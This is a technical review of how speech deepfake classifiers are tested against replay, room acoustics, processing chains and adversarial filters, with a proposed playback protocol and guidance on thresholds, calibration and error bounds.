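Differences in training probably explain much of this. T07, T23 and T04 had used RIRs or simulated rooms to vary their training data, while T16 and T01 had not. The simulated test, which convolved speech with an RIR, therefore partly measured whether a classifier had been trained on such speech. A deepfake test could have a similar problem if one developer has trained on convolved speech and another has not.

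In the real recordings, a replay was harder to detect when the attacker used a better microphone or loudspeaker, or recorded the victim from closer. Detection performance also varied less across rooms and devices in the simulated set than in the real recordings. Liu and colleagues think the estimated responses may have lost some of the acoustic differences. They caution against using simulated data to predict performance in real rooms unless the simulation faithfully reproduces the rooms and devices.

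These costs show that a simulation can still rank systems incorrectly even when it uses responses measured in the right rooms with the right microphones. They do not directly measure how well the systems would detect synthetic speech.

### Newer datasets and what they count as fake

Studies label re-recorded genuine speech differently. Müller and colleagues label it genuine because a person spoke the words. *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) labels it an attack because someone could replay a victim's real voice to fool a bank. Both choices are reasonable, but EERs based on them are not comparable.

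EchoFake has 81,890 clips in four groups: genuine, synthetic, replayed genuine and replayed synthetic. Its training set and its easier test set share 16 playback setups, which combine two playback devices, two recorders, two rooms and two distances (15 and 50 centimetres). The harder test set has new speakers, five more generators and four new setups in a larger room, with the microphone 30 centimetres away. The team gave all four groups the same loudness adjustment and MP3 compression.

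Their best classifier, based on wav2vec 2.0 and trained on EchoFake, had an EER of 0.27% on the easier set and 11.86% on the harder one. At the threshold behind the second figure, it flagged these proportions of each group:

| Clips | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 11.8% |
| Synthetic | 99.7% |
| Replayed genuine | 67.6% |
| Replayed synthetic | 97.1% |

Under EchoFake's labels, the classifier's main weakness is that it accepted a third of the replayed genuine clips. Under ReplayDF's labels, the same classifier would be excellent at detecting replayed fakes but would raise false alarms on two-thirds of replayed genuine speech. It would be nearly useless to a newsroom checking a clip filmed from a television, but a bank that wants to reject all playback might be fairly satisfied with it.

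Training on replayed clips helped. When Zhang and colleagues removed these clips without changing the amount of training data, the average EER over six datasets rose by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the classifier. On the five datasets without deliberate replay, removing them left the average EER unchanged for one classifier and raised it for the other two.

A commercial classifier has since shown the same weakness as the classifier in ReplayDF, missing many more fakes after replay but still passing nearly all genuine speech. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, tested their company's product on EchoFake and kept the original labels, so replayed genuine speech counted as genuine. Replay cut the share of fakes it caught from 99.8% to 57.6%, while the share of genuine speech it passed fell only from 99.9% to 99.4%. The classifier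 did well on ASVspoof 5, with an EER of 0.14%.

Detection was lowest for recordings made with wired earbuds (38%), with a Samsung Galaxy A54 (44%), or at 50 centimetres (44%). The earbuds alone may not explain the 38%, because Zhang and colleagues used them only in the larger room at 30 centimetres. The speech generator mattered at least as much as the recording conditions. With original and replayed clips pooled, the product caught 96.2% of the fakes from SpeechT5, an older system, but only 60.7% of those from LLaSA. If it caught nearly all of LLaSA's original clips, it caught only about a fifth of the replayed ones.

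*AT-ADD* (2026) reports better results from a competition, where the five leading systems caught an average of 83.2% of replayed fakes from EchoFake and 86.7% from the organisers' own replay set. Both sets were still harder than every other condition except one generator, BigVGAN. The systems' results differed widely, although several teams had simulated replay in training.

### A defence that learns about replay separately

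He and colleagues designed their classifier, ReplayFactor, to detect whether a person or a machine produced the speech in a clip and whether the clip has been replayed. A separate branch of the network learns each task. The replay branch also receives hand-designed features that are sensitive to fine changes in frequency response. An extra training loss encourages similar representations for clips that share an answer on a task, so the first branch should represent a genuine clip and its replayed counterpart similarly. A final layer combines both branches to assign one of EchoFake's four labels.

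On EchoFake's harder set, the EER was 3.05%, compared with the 11.86% that Zhang and colleagues had reported. Part of that improvement came from a better pretrained encoder. The same encoder with AASIST but without the new design had an EER of 7.26%, so the design accounts for about 4 of the 9 percentage points. Removing the hand-designed features raised the EER to 8.11%.

The improvement did not carry over well to ReplayDF. He and colleagues measured F1, a score that is high only if a classifier finds most examples of a class and rarely mislabels others as that class. ReplayFactor scored 38% for replayed genuine speech and 40% for replayed synthetic speech. Both scores were well above those of the alternatives they tested but too low for practical use. ReplayFactor was trained on English, and ReplayDF differs from its training data in languages, generators and devices all at once.

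The team also built ReplayFake-CN, a set of about 185,000 replayed Chinese fakes. It uses 22 generators, nine loudspeakers and ten recorders (eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses), at distances of 10, 30 and 50 centimetres. They held out some generators and devices from training, with these results:

| Absent from training | Replayed fakes labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Generators | 97.0% |
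| Devices | 83.0% |
| Both | 73.8% |

Unfamiliar devices caused far more errors than unfamiliar generators. ReplayFactor scored 85.4% overall, slightly better than the simpler AASIST version's 84.2%. He and colleagues think the much larger training set left less room for improvement.

These accuracies may also be too high. The replayed fakes in the training data came from ReplayFake-CN, while the other three classes came from the company's private recordings. A classifier could therefore learn partly to recognise the collection rather than the replayed fakes. Because ReplayFake-CN contains no genuine speech, the test would not reveal this.

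### A playback protocol

The protocol below draws on these studies and tries to avoid their main gaps. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Decide what replayed genuine speech should count as.** A newsroom would usually call it genuine. A bank that wants only live callers might call it an attack. Testers can keep all four of EchoFake's groups in the results so that others can apply a different rule.
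2. **Choose devices from the intended use.** A small test might use three loudspeakers (a phone, a laptop and a good studio monitor) and three microphones. Expensive equipment belongs in the test because it can preserve a convincing voice better than a cheap phone.
3. **Use at least two distances.** The deepfake datasets above mostly stay within 50 centimetres. That suits a fraudster holding two phones together, but a test for a meeting room or smart speaker should go to two metres or more.
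4. **Fix the playback level.** Set the speech to a normal conversational level with a sound meter at the microphone, and add a run near the loudspeaker's maximum to bring out distortion. If the volume stays fixed while the distance grows, the SNR falls too, so change one at a time.
5. **Measure every setup.** Play a sweep before and after the speech and calculate the RIR, T60 and DRR. Record some silence for the background noise. If the two sweeps give different responses, something moved.
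6. **Replay both classes together.** Use matched pairs and mix genuine and synthetic clips in random order, so that a passing lorry or a warming loudspeaker does not affect mainly one class.
7. **Make a simulated twin of every recording.** Convolve the original clip with the RIR of its setup and add the recorded background noise at the right level.
8. **Hold out whole rooms and devices.** A developer may train on some setups, but at least one room, one loudspeaker and one microphone should appear only in the final test.

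Three loudspeakers, three microphones, two distances and three rooms give 54 setups. Playing 40 matched pairs of six-second clips in each setup would produce 4,320 recordings and take a little over seven hours, plus the time to move equipment. Repeating 20 of the pairs in every setup makes the setups comparable. Using 20 new pairs in each setup for the rest brings the total to 1,100 different pairs and covers many more voices and sentences.

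Phones often adjust volume and remove noise while recording. Testers who want to measure the effect of the room should switch this processing off, then repeat some recordings with it on if users will have it on. All versions of a clip need the same file format and loudness. They should also start at the same word, because playback adds a delay and a room adds a tail of echoes.

Replayed genuine speech differs from a live caller's speech because it has passed through a loudspeaker and contains the acoustics of both the place where the person spoke and the place where the tester played the clip. Liu and colleagues note that their challenge lacked recordings of people speaking directly to the microphone. A deepfake test should include some, made in the same rooms and at the same distances. Without them, a classifier that learns to recognise loudspeakers could score much better or worse than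 it would on real calls.

The simulated twins show how far testers can trust cheaper simulations. If y is the re-recorded clip, h the measured response, w the background noise and s the classifier's score, the error of the simulation for that clip is

d(x) = s(y) − s(h ∗ x + w).

Testers should average d separately for genuine and synthetic clips in each setup. If both averages are near zero, this suggests that they can extend that classifier's test with more simulated rooms. If d is large at high volume but small at normal volume, loudspeaker distortion is the likely reason. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) uses simulated recordings from several microphones to study such factors under controlled conditions.

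When testers compare several classifiers, they should check d for each one, since a simulation that works well for one classifier may give misleading results for another. If the real recordings and their simulated twins rank the classifiers differently, testers should choose based on the real recordings.

For held-out setups, testers should report separate error rates for a new room with familiar devices, new devices in a familiar room, and a new room with new devices, because the three can differ considerably. They should also keep the sweeps and RIRs from these setups away from developers. Training on those RIRs would give a classifier the advantage that W2V2-AASIST had in ReplayDF, even if none of the test clips were in its training data.

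## Searching for the worst case

A fixed grid covers the conditions its designer thought of, mostly one at a time. Real recordings pass through several changes in a row, and the combined effect is hard to predict from the separate ones. In *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026), a public classifier called Arena-500M had an EER of 36.0% with added noise and 17.1% with MP3 compression. With both, the EER was 29.1%, and with noise and each of two other codecs it was 23.5% and 21.7%. The classifier was more accurate with noise and a codec than with noise alone, perhaps because a codec discards some of the noise. In the simulated microphone chain of Xue and colleagues, by contrast, steps that did little harm alone did much more in sequence.

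The order in which noise and compression are applied also matters. A low-bitrate codec uses some of its limited bits to encode any noise already in the recording, so it encodes the speech less accurately. Noise added after compression doesn't have this effect.

If Δ is the change in a clip's score, the interaction between changes A and B is

I = Δ(A then B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

For example, if reverberation alone raises the score by 0.2, MP3 alone raises it by 0.1, and the two together raise it by 0.7, the interaction is 0.4. Comparing Δ(A then B) with Δ(B then A) gives the effect of order. With 110 possible changes, there are about 12,000 ordered pairs and 1.3 million chains of three per clip, so testers have to search for bad combinations instead of trying them all.

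### Simple changes chosen by hand

In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tried to break classifiers without inside knowledge, as security testers do with computer networks. They applied 17 simple changes, one at a time, to 200 genuine and 200 synthetic clips from each of two datasets, ASVspoof 2019 and MLAAD. They tested six public classifiers and several commercial ones. The table averages the published results of three commercial classifiers over both datasets.

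| Change | Genuine clips labelled correctly | Synthetic clips labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% |
| Speed | 16% | 92% |
| Pitch | 19% | 93% |
| Echo | 51% | 97% |
| Background music | 91% | 72% |
| High-pass filter | 91% | 56% |

Classifiers can fail in opposite ways on the same kind of audio, so a tester can't rely on a list of weak points found in someone else's classifier. Music mostly made the commercial classifiers miss fakes, but it made the six public ones label genuine speech as fake. On ASVspoof 2019 clips with music, the public classifiers correctly labelled 42% of the genuine speech and 91% of the fakes.

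DeePen did not screen altered clips for quality, and it chose the strength of each change at random from a wide range, so some clips must have sounded obviously altered. Müller and colleagues argue that this matters little, because listeners accept music or a poor phone connection, and an attacker might only want to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. The argument is more convincing for music than for the speed changes, which caused the most errors.

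### How Proteus automates the search

In June 2026 Müller and colleagues described Proteus, a program that searches for harmful chains automatically. Their employer, Resemble AI, sells deepfake detection and runs Proteus against its own product. The program needs only the classifier's scores. It has 35 types of transformation, including codecs, noise, reverberation, filters, volume processing and music, and their different settings bring the total to about 110 variants. The search goes level by level:

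1. Apply every variant to a clip on its own.
2. Discard any result that fails the gate on WER and speaker similarity, and send the rest to the classifier.
3. Rank the chains by how far they moved the score in either direction, and keep the best K.
4. Extend each of these with every compatible variant, without repeating the last step, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when longer chains no longer move the score much further.

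With V variants, each new level requires at most K × V trials per clip. If K were 10, the third level would take 1,100 trials instead of 1.3 million.

Because the search keeps only the best K chains, it is not exhaustive, although Müller and colleagues describe it that way. It drops a first step that barely moves the score, even if that step would have made the next one far more damaging. If genuine and synthetic clips share a ranking and the scores of the genuine clips move further, the search will also use most of its later trials on genuine speech. Testers can avoid this by ranking each class separately and giving both the same number of trials.

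To reach longer chains, the team proposed an agent that learns which transformation to apply next. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), where s is the last type applied and a is the next one. After each trial it updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the extra change in score, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the possible next types a′, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose that the agent adds MP3 after a simulated room and the score moves by 0.33, and that the best known step after MP3 is worth 0.24. With α at 0.5 and a starting value of zero, the new value is 0.5 × (0.33 + 0.24), or about 0.29. The agent therefore gives MP3 credit for what it makes possible later as well as for its immediate effect.

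The table has 36 states (35 types and a starting point) and 35 actions, so it holds only 1,260 values. That makes it quick to learn, but each state records only the last type applied. MP3 would have the same value after "room, gain control" as after "noise, gain control", although the sound would be quite different. The team had not finished evaluating the agent and published no results for it.

### What the published run found

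The published run used only the level-by-level search. It started from four genuine clips and four synthetic ones and tried 17,405 chains of two or three steps, or about 2,200 per clip, which is less than 0.2% of the possible chains of those lengths. The gate rejected 72% of them, leaving 4,847. In all of the 100 largest score changes, genuine speech moved towards "synthetic".

One of the published chains ran as follows, on a scale where 0 means genuine and 1 means synthetic:

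| Step | Change in score | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated room | +0.39 | 0.39 |
| MP3 compression | +0.33 | 0.72 |
| Spectral gating, a form of noise removal | +0.24 | 0.96 |

Since the score can't exceed 1, the clip must have started at 0.04 or below. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still count as genuine after the simulated room but as synthetic after the MP3. A grid that tested only this room setting would have recorded a correct answer.

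Each of the three numbers measures what a step added after the steps before it, so it may not match the step's effect alone. MP3 added 0.33 to this clip after this room, but 0.51 in another chain, where it followed a simulated room and automatic gain control. Müller and colleagues think the gain control had prepared the signal for MP3, since it had added only 0.13 itself. This is plausible, but they do not report what MP3 did without the gain control, and they withhold the settings, which may differ between the chains. A tester could measure the interaction by scoring the same clip with each step alone, each pair and the full chain, and then changing the order.

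The upper limit of the scale also distorts the comparison. In another chain, synthetic reverberation moved the score by 0.78, and the Opus codec then moved it by 0.21, nearly all the distance left to the limit. Opus might have had a much larger effect if it had been applied first. Comparing log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), instead of raw scores s reduces this problem.

The run is convincing evidence that ordinary processing can reverse this classifier's verdict on a real person's speech, since a company has little reason to invent failures in its own product. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the 100 largest changes came from at most four recordings and perhaps mostly from one. The run also does not rule out reversed verdicts on fake speech. Müller and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed in each class, and a fake could cross the threshold without its change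 being among the 100 largest.

On the company's website, Müller and colleagues call false alarms "the right failure mode" for a security product and say they found no reliable way to make fakes pass as genuine. Eight clips are too few to support that claim, which comes from the product's maker. Outsiders can't repeat the run because its settings are unpublished, although publishing them would also help attackers.

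### Searching the generator's inputs

Proteus alters finished recordings, whereas *FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) searches for sentences and voice settings that make a speech generator produce convincing fakes without later processing. A language model proposes the inputs, the generator produces the speech, and the classifier scores the result. The language model then receives its earlier attempts and their scores and proposes new inputs.

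Left alone, it would probably repeat one successful trick. FoeGlass therefore compares the WavLM features w of each new clip x′ with those of every earlier clip z:

d(x′) = 1 − max cos(w(x′), w(z)).

If d is too small, the program prompts the language model to vary the text. As a baseline, the same language model generated inputs without feedback. The table shows miss rates averaged across eight public classifiers.

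| Speech generator | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| VITS | 33% | 68% |
| Kokoro-82M | 57% | 64% |
| XTTS v2 | 25% | 61% |

One classifier was trained on ASVspoof 5, a dataset that includes VITS speech. It missed 0.4% of the VITS clips in the dataset, 17% of new VITS clips made without feedback, and 81% of VITS clips from a search that began with three examples. The clips in a public dataset can therefore be a poor sample of what a generator can produce.

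Four of the eight classifiers missed more than 95% of the Kokoro clips even without a search. The most robust one missed about 4–5% of the XTTS v2 clips with or without feedback. Dehdashtian and colleagues did not test commercial products. They searched only for missed fakes, so their method can't replace a search for false alarms.

### Filters optimised against a classifier

With full access to a classifier, an attacker can use its gradients instead of trial and error. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, optimised a short filter m for each speech generator:

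maximise over m: Σ_i G(x_i ∗ m),

where the x_i are fakes from that generator, G is the classifier's score for genuine speech, and ∗ is convolution. An ordinary adversarial perturbation fits one recording, but this filter works on new sentences from the same generator and can run in real time. The optimisation holds the filter's central value at 1, so that the original speech still passes through.

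The team optimised the filters on half of the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation fakes and tested them on the other half. The third classifier in the table combines wav2vec 2.0 with a graph attention back end like AASIST's. Each EER with a filter is the highest obtained across seven filter lengths.

| Filter optimised against | AASIST | RawNet2 | wav2vec 2.0 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
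| AASIST | 13.9% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| RawNet2 | 2.4% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 classifier | 0.2% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

The filters transferred unevenly between classifiers. Those made for AASIST did more damage to RawNet2 than RawNet2's own filters did. Filters made for AASIST and RawNet2 raised the wav2vec 2.0 classifier's EER to 3.6% at most, compared with 12.3% for the filters made for it. The wav2vec 2.0 filters also worked against RawNet2, but they made fakes easier for AASIST to detect. The table somewhat overstates how well the transferred attacks would work in practice, because an attacker without access to the target could not tell which filter length would work best. Long filters also added audible reverberation and could damage the cloned voice so much that it no longer fooled a speaker-recognition system.

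Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, aimed a more complex filter at speaker recognition instead. It adds distortion as well as filtering, and it minimises

1 − cos(e(M(x)), e(y)),

where M(x) is the filtered fake, y is a real recording of the victim, and e describes the speaker's voice. The filtered fakes fooled speaker recognition more often, but AASIST detected them better than the plain ones for nearly all of the 13 generators. An automatic measure of speech quality also fell sharply. Success against one part of a voice-security system can therefore expose the attack to another part, and a test of such a system should score the combined decision.

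### The adversarial fakes in ASVspoof 5

Seven of the 16 kinds of fake in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set use these filters: three use Malafide, three use Malacopula and one uses both. *ASVspoof 5* reports that contributors also tuned their speech generators against surrogate classifiers, including AASIST and RawNet2. Testing a new classifier on the dataset therefore means testing it against attacks designed to fool other models.

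The later results paper, *ASVspoof 5* (2026), compares teams that could train only on the challenge data with teams that could use pretrained encoders. In the restricted group, Malafide raised the detection cost substantially and Malacopula raised it less, as expected given their targets. But the group's best system did better on two of the filtered attacks than on the unfiltered versions. With pretrained encoders, the detection cost fell for every type of fake, and the filtered fakes were only somewhat harder to detect than the rest.

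The hardest fakes in both groups were non-adversarial. In the restricted group they came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins pieces of recorded speech, and in the other group they came from YourTTS. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* describes a more recent classifier that had an EER of 7.74% on YourTTS and 4.97% on one of the Malacopula attacks. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a system that also checks the speaker, for which six of the seven adversarial attacks were still among the most troublesome.

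Selvarajan and colleagues report even better results for their company's product, which detected at least 99.9% of the fakes made with either filter. Nearly half of its 302 misses on the dataset were YourTTS clips. But the filters have not changed since 2024 and did not target this product. The team notes that such a benchmark does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

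### When an attack transfers

Whether old attacks are a fair test depends on how well attacks transfer between models. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found almost no transfer of inaudible perturbations between speech denoisers, even between three versions of the same model. Perturbations optimised against several similar models had only a minor effect on a new one. However, the study tested denoisers, not classifiers, and strictly limited how audible the perturbations could be. Attackers who can leave audible traces, as most phone fraudsters can, have more freedom.

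FoeGlass gives more direct evidence about speech classifiers. Fakes that its search found using one classifier usually fooled the other seven more often than the baseline clips did. They may transfer better because they contain no delicate perturbation that could fail on a different model.

An average success rate can also understate the worst case. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested how well two kinds of attack transferred among 60 classifiers, apparently for images rather than speech. Averaged over all source models, the attacks succeeded 7% and 20% of the time. With the best combination of source and attack for each target, the average success rate was 64%, even excluding sources with the same design and training data as the target. An attacker would not know the best combination in advance, but could find it by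 trying many if the service allows enough queries.

A thorough test of a speech classifier should therefore include an attack that uses the classifier's own gradients, which its developer can always run, and attacks from several surrogates with different designs and training data. Testers should report the result of the most successful surrogate attack alongside the average. They should optimise attacks on one set of clips and measure success on another, as Panariello and colleagues did, and pass genuine speech through the same filters in case the classifier uses the filter itself as a shortcut.

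### Retraining and searching again

Resemble AI applies the chains that Proteus finds to both genuine and synthetic speech in its training data, then runs Proteus on the newly trained model. Müller and colleagues do not report results from before and after this training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

DeePen does provide such figures for a classifier based on wav2vec 2.0. Retraining it with all 17 changes raised its average accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 clips from 82.0% to 94.9%. Training with only nine of the changes gave 94.6%, which the team took as a sign that the benefit extends to unfamiliar changes. However, most of the other eight changes had caused few errors even before retraining. The only large gain among them was for pitch, from 55% to 79%, and the nine included speed, a closely related change. Accuracy on the low-pass filter, also absent from training, did not improve.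 The team had also chosen the nine by looking at results for all 17, so the other eight were not an independent test.

The averages also hide a drop in the detection of pitch-shifted fakes. After training with all 17 changes, the classifier labelled 95% of pitch-shifted genuine clips correctly, up from 11%, but its detection of pitch-shifted fakes fell from 99% to about 65%, judging from the published averages. Before retraining, it had labelled almost every pitch-shifted clip as fake; afterwards, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed many more fakes. Accuracy on unaltered clips barely changed, so testing only on those clips would not have revealed the drop.

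Dehdashtian and colleagues retrained a classifier called RawNetLite on fakes from their search. Its error rate on ordinary VITS speech fell from 49.6% to 8.2%, compared with 29.6% after training on fakes made without feedback. (The paper labels these figures as accuracy, but they fall as the classifier improves.) Training on difficult examples helped, but the team did not repeat the search on the retrained classifier. A second search might have found new weak points just as easily.

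A retrained classifier needs a fresh search because the old search followed the old model's scores. Retesting the classifier on the chains it was just trained on mainly shows whether the training worked. The new search should start from scratch with new clips. It should also run the same number of trials, because a longer search finds more failures and a developer could make any classifier look better by searching less. If each chain had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of reversing a verdict, a search of 30 chains would find a failure 3% of the time, and a search of 5,000 would find one 99% of the time.

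Held-out chains measure how often the classifier fails on processing that neither the training nor the search has used. The worst chain from a search can't give that rate, because the search selected it for its effect on particular clips. Before the first search, testers should set aside some clips and whole families of transformations, not just a few settings. Speed and pitch should count as one family, since training on one helps with the other. After retraining, testers apply the held-out chains to matched pairs and report false alarms and misses separately, along with results on clean speech and the original grid. If the developer uses those results to adjust the classifier, the next round needs new held-out chains.

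## Judging the results

### One threshold for every condition

A robustness test gives two error rates for each condition, but many papers report only the equal error rate (EER), which is measured at the threshold where the two rates are equal. That threshold is reset for every condition. A bank has to keep one threshold across all conditions, so either error rate can be much higher than the EER.

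*When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured this difference for a public classifier that combines XLS-R with AASIST. Zhou and Wang set the classifier's threshold on ASVspoof 2019 and used the same threshold on two other datasets. The last two rows of the table come from the replay tests by Müller and colleagues, who kept W2V2-AASIST's threshold at 50%.

| Test speech | EER | False alarms, fixed threshold | Misses, fixed threshold |
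|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| ReplayDF, original clips | 4.7% | 1.7% | 9% |
| ReplayDF, re-recorded clips | 18.2% | 2.3% | 45% |

On the In-the-Wild dataset, one classifier rejected nearly four in five genuine clips. On re-recorded speech, the other labelled 97.7% of genuine clips correctly but caught only 59.4% of the fakes from XTTS v2. Neither their EERs (11.2% and 18.2%) nor the average of the two error rates at the fixed threshold shows that the classifiers failed in opposite directions. A buyer should therefore ask for separate false-alarm and miss rates for every condition, measured at the threshold the classifier will use.

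The EER is still worth reporting because it shows whether a different threshold could help. On In-the-Wild, a better threshold would cut false alarms from 78.7% to 11.2%, but the classifier would then miss 11.2% of fakes. If the EER is close to 50%, changing the threshold will help very little.

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) presents a public leaderboard that lists both an average EER, which uses a separate threshold for each dataset, and a pooled EER, which uses one threshold for all of them. The commercial classifier Whispeak had an average EER of 3.17% and a pooled EER of 8.06%. Modulate (2026), whose classifier led the leaderboard on 19 August, defines "detection accuracy" as 100% minus the average EER, which gives 98.9%. To get that accuracy, a customer would need a separate threshold for each of the 14 datasets, chosen using the correct labels.

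### How many alarms are right

Suppose that a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them with synthetic voices, and that its classifier has a 5% error rate for each class. It catches 95 fakes and raises false alarms on 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine calls. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or 1.9%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f],

where π is the proportion of fakes, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate.

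Catching all 100 fakes would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 2.0%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand for half the alarms to be correct. Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of fakes than a bank's calls do. In a set with equal numbers of real and fake recordings, 95% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

### Calibration and the cost of errors

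A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that a clip is synthetic. Calibration converts scores into a quantity with a fixed meaning. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, use the log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ = log [p(s | synthetic) / p(s | genuine)],

which compares how often synthetic and genuine speech produce a score s. If ℓ is zero, the score favours neither class. If it is log 3, the score supports "synthetic" by three to one.

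One simple method assumes that the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread σ. If the synthetic scores average μ_f and the genuine ones μ_r, then

ℓ = a·s + b, with a = (μ_f − μ_r)/σ² and b = −a(μ_f + μ_r)/2.

For example, suppose that on clean recordings synthetic speech scores 4 on average, genuine speech scores 0, and the spread is 2. A score of 5 gives ℓ = 3, so synthetic speech produces it about 20 times as often as genuine speech. If background noise raises the genuine average to 2 and changes nothing else, the same score gives ℓ = 1, and synthetic speech produces it only about 2.7 times as often. A bank that had calibrated on clean speech would overstate the evidence against a caller with background noise more than sevenfold. Calibration therefore needs labelled recordings from the conditions in which the classifier will be used.

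Calibrating without labels is risky. Zhou and Wang tried a method that treats the top quarter of scores as genuine speech and the bottom quarter as fake, then adjusts the threshold to separate them. On In-the-Wild, it cut false alarms from 78.7% to 47.3%, while misses rose to 1.5%. On their ASVspoof 2021 sample, 96% of the clips were fake, so even the top quarter was mostly fake, and the adjusted classifier accepted every clip as genuine. Zhou and Wang also prove that a strictly increasing change to the scores cannot alter the EER, because the clips stay in the same order. If a vendor says that such a calibration lowered its EER, something is wrong with the test.

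With calibrated scores, an operator can set the threshold from the costs of the two errors. The rule is to flag a clip if

ℓ > log(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) + log(P(genuine) / P(synthetic)).

If one call in 1,000 is fake and a false alarm costs as much as a missed fake, the likelihood ratio must exceed 999 to justify an alarm. If an alarm instead costs the bank $5 for a call back to the customer, and a missed fake costs $5,000, the required ratio is about 1. Even the classifier whose alarms are correct 1.9% of the time would then be worth using, since its false alarms would cost about $25,000 and the 95 fakes it caught would have cost $475,000. The calculation would change if an alarm froze the customer's account, because each false alarm would cost more.

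A newsroom usually examines clips that someone already doubts, so fakes are more common among them. A miss can lead the newsroom to publish a fake, while a false alarm can help a politician dismiss a real recording (the "liar's dividend"). In *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*, Ahmed (2026) suggests keeping misses low in fraud screening and false alarms low in journalism. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells a classifier, but the advice is reasonable. A newsroom can also delay publication and look for the original recording.

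Negroni and colleagues explain that the forensic examiner reports the likelihood ratio and the court weighs it against the other evidence and the consequences of error. The examiner should be careful with very large ratios. European forensic guidelines describe a ratio above a million as extremely strong support, but a few hundred calibration clips cannot show what happens in one genuine clip out of a million, so a ratio that large would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curves.

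An "uncertain" verdict lets the operator send doubtful clips to a person. The usual method is to set two thresholds and mark clips that score between them as uncertain. This misses wrong scores near 0 or 1, such as that of the genuine clip in the Proteus run whose score went from almost 0 to almost 1. Clips recorded in conditions that the calibration did not cover should also count as uncertain, whatever their score. The tester should report how often clips in each class get this verdict, because marking difficult clips as uncertain can make a classifier look accurate.

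### Which way the errors go

Replay has mostly hidden fakes, while noise and chains of processing have mostly made genuine speech look fake. The exceptions help to explain why.

| Change | Main new error | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, Müller and colleagues | Missed fakes | Detailed results for one classifier |
| Replay, Selvarajan and colleagues | Missed fakes | The company tested its own product |
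| Background noise, Sen and colleagues | False alarms, especially with frozen encoders | No confidence intervals |
| Processing chains, Proteus | False alarms | Eight source clips, and only the largest changes |
| Speech enhancement, Zhu and colleagues | False alarms | Genuine clips only |
| DAC and EnCodec at low bitrates, Kim and colleagues | False alarms | Depends on the codec |
| X-Codec, Kim and colleagues | Missed fakes | Depends on the codec |

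Training data can reverse the direction of a classifier's errors, even when the recordings and network design stay the same. When Müller and colleagues trained W2V2-AASIST on ODSS, it labelled 78% of replayed clips correctly, and nearly all its errors were missed fakes. When they trained it on ASVspoof 2019 or Fake-or-Real, its accuracy was 55% and 49.5% respectively, close to the 50% it would get by giving every clip the same label. These two versions may have mistaken poor sound for a sign of synthesis, a problem the researchers warn about, but readers cannot check the direction of the errors because separate error rates for real and fake clips are not published for these versions. The threshold also accounted for some of the errors. The ASVspoof 2019 version had an EER of 34.7%, so a new threshold would have raised its accuracy to about 65%.

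The type of distortion also matters, since differences in training data cannot explain why the codecs in Kim's study had opposite effects. Severity may explain part of the contrast between noise and replay, because the noise in the replay study was much milder than the levels at which errors clustered in Sen's study.

Some test designs limit the kinds of error that altering the audio can cause. In the SAFE challenge, the organisers altered only the fakes, so their changes could cause missed fakes but not false alarms. The labels also affect how errors are counted. Zhang and colleagues and He and colleagues label replayed genuine speech as an attack, so accepting it counts as a missed attack. In the RADAR challenge, Luong and colleagues altered genuine and fake audio in the same way, but they report equal error rates (EERs), which do not show whether the changes caused more missed fakes or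 more false alarms.

These results do not support a general rule about replay or noise. To find the cause of a particular classifier's errors, a tester can apply replay, noise and a codec to both real and fake speech, then repeat the test on versions trained on different data. If the direction of the errors changes with the training data, the developer may be able to correct it. If it stays the same in every version, the distortion itself is the more likely cause.

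### How certain the error rates are

A classifier that makes no errors in 100 independent trials could still have an error rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors is 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 2.95%.

This limit is one-sided. The two-sided interval used earlier for speech recognisers gives an upper limit of 3.7%. For larger tests with no errors, the one-sided limit is about 3/n, where n is the number of clips. Showing that a bank's false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 independent genuine clips with no errors.

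*MerkleSpeech* (2026), a paper on speech watermarks, gives an exact upper limit of this kind whenever its test finds no false positives. The test uses 1.5 million short windows of sound, so the limit would be about two in a million. But windows cut from the same recording share a voice, a microphone and a room, so they provide less information than the same number of separate recordings.

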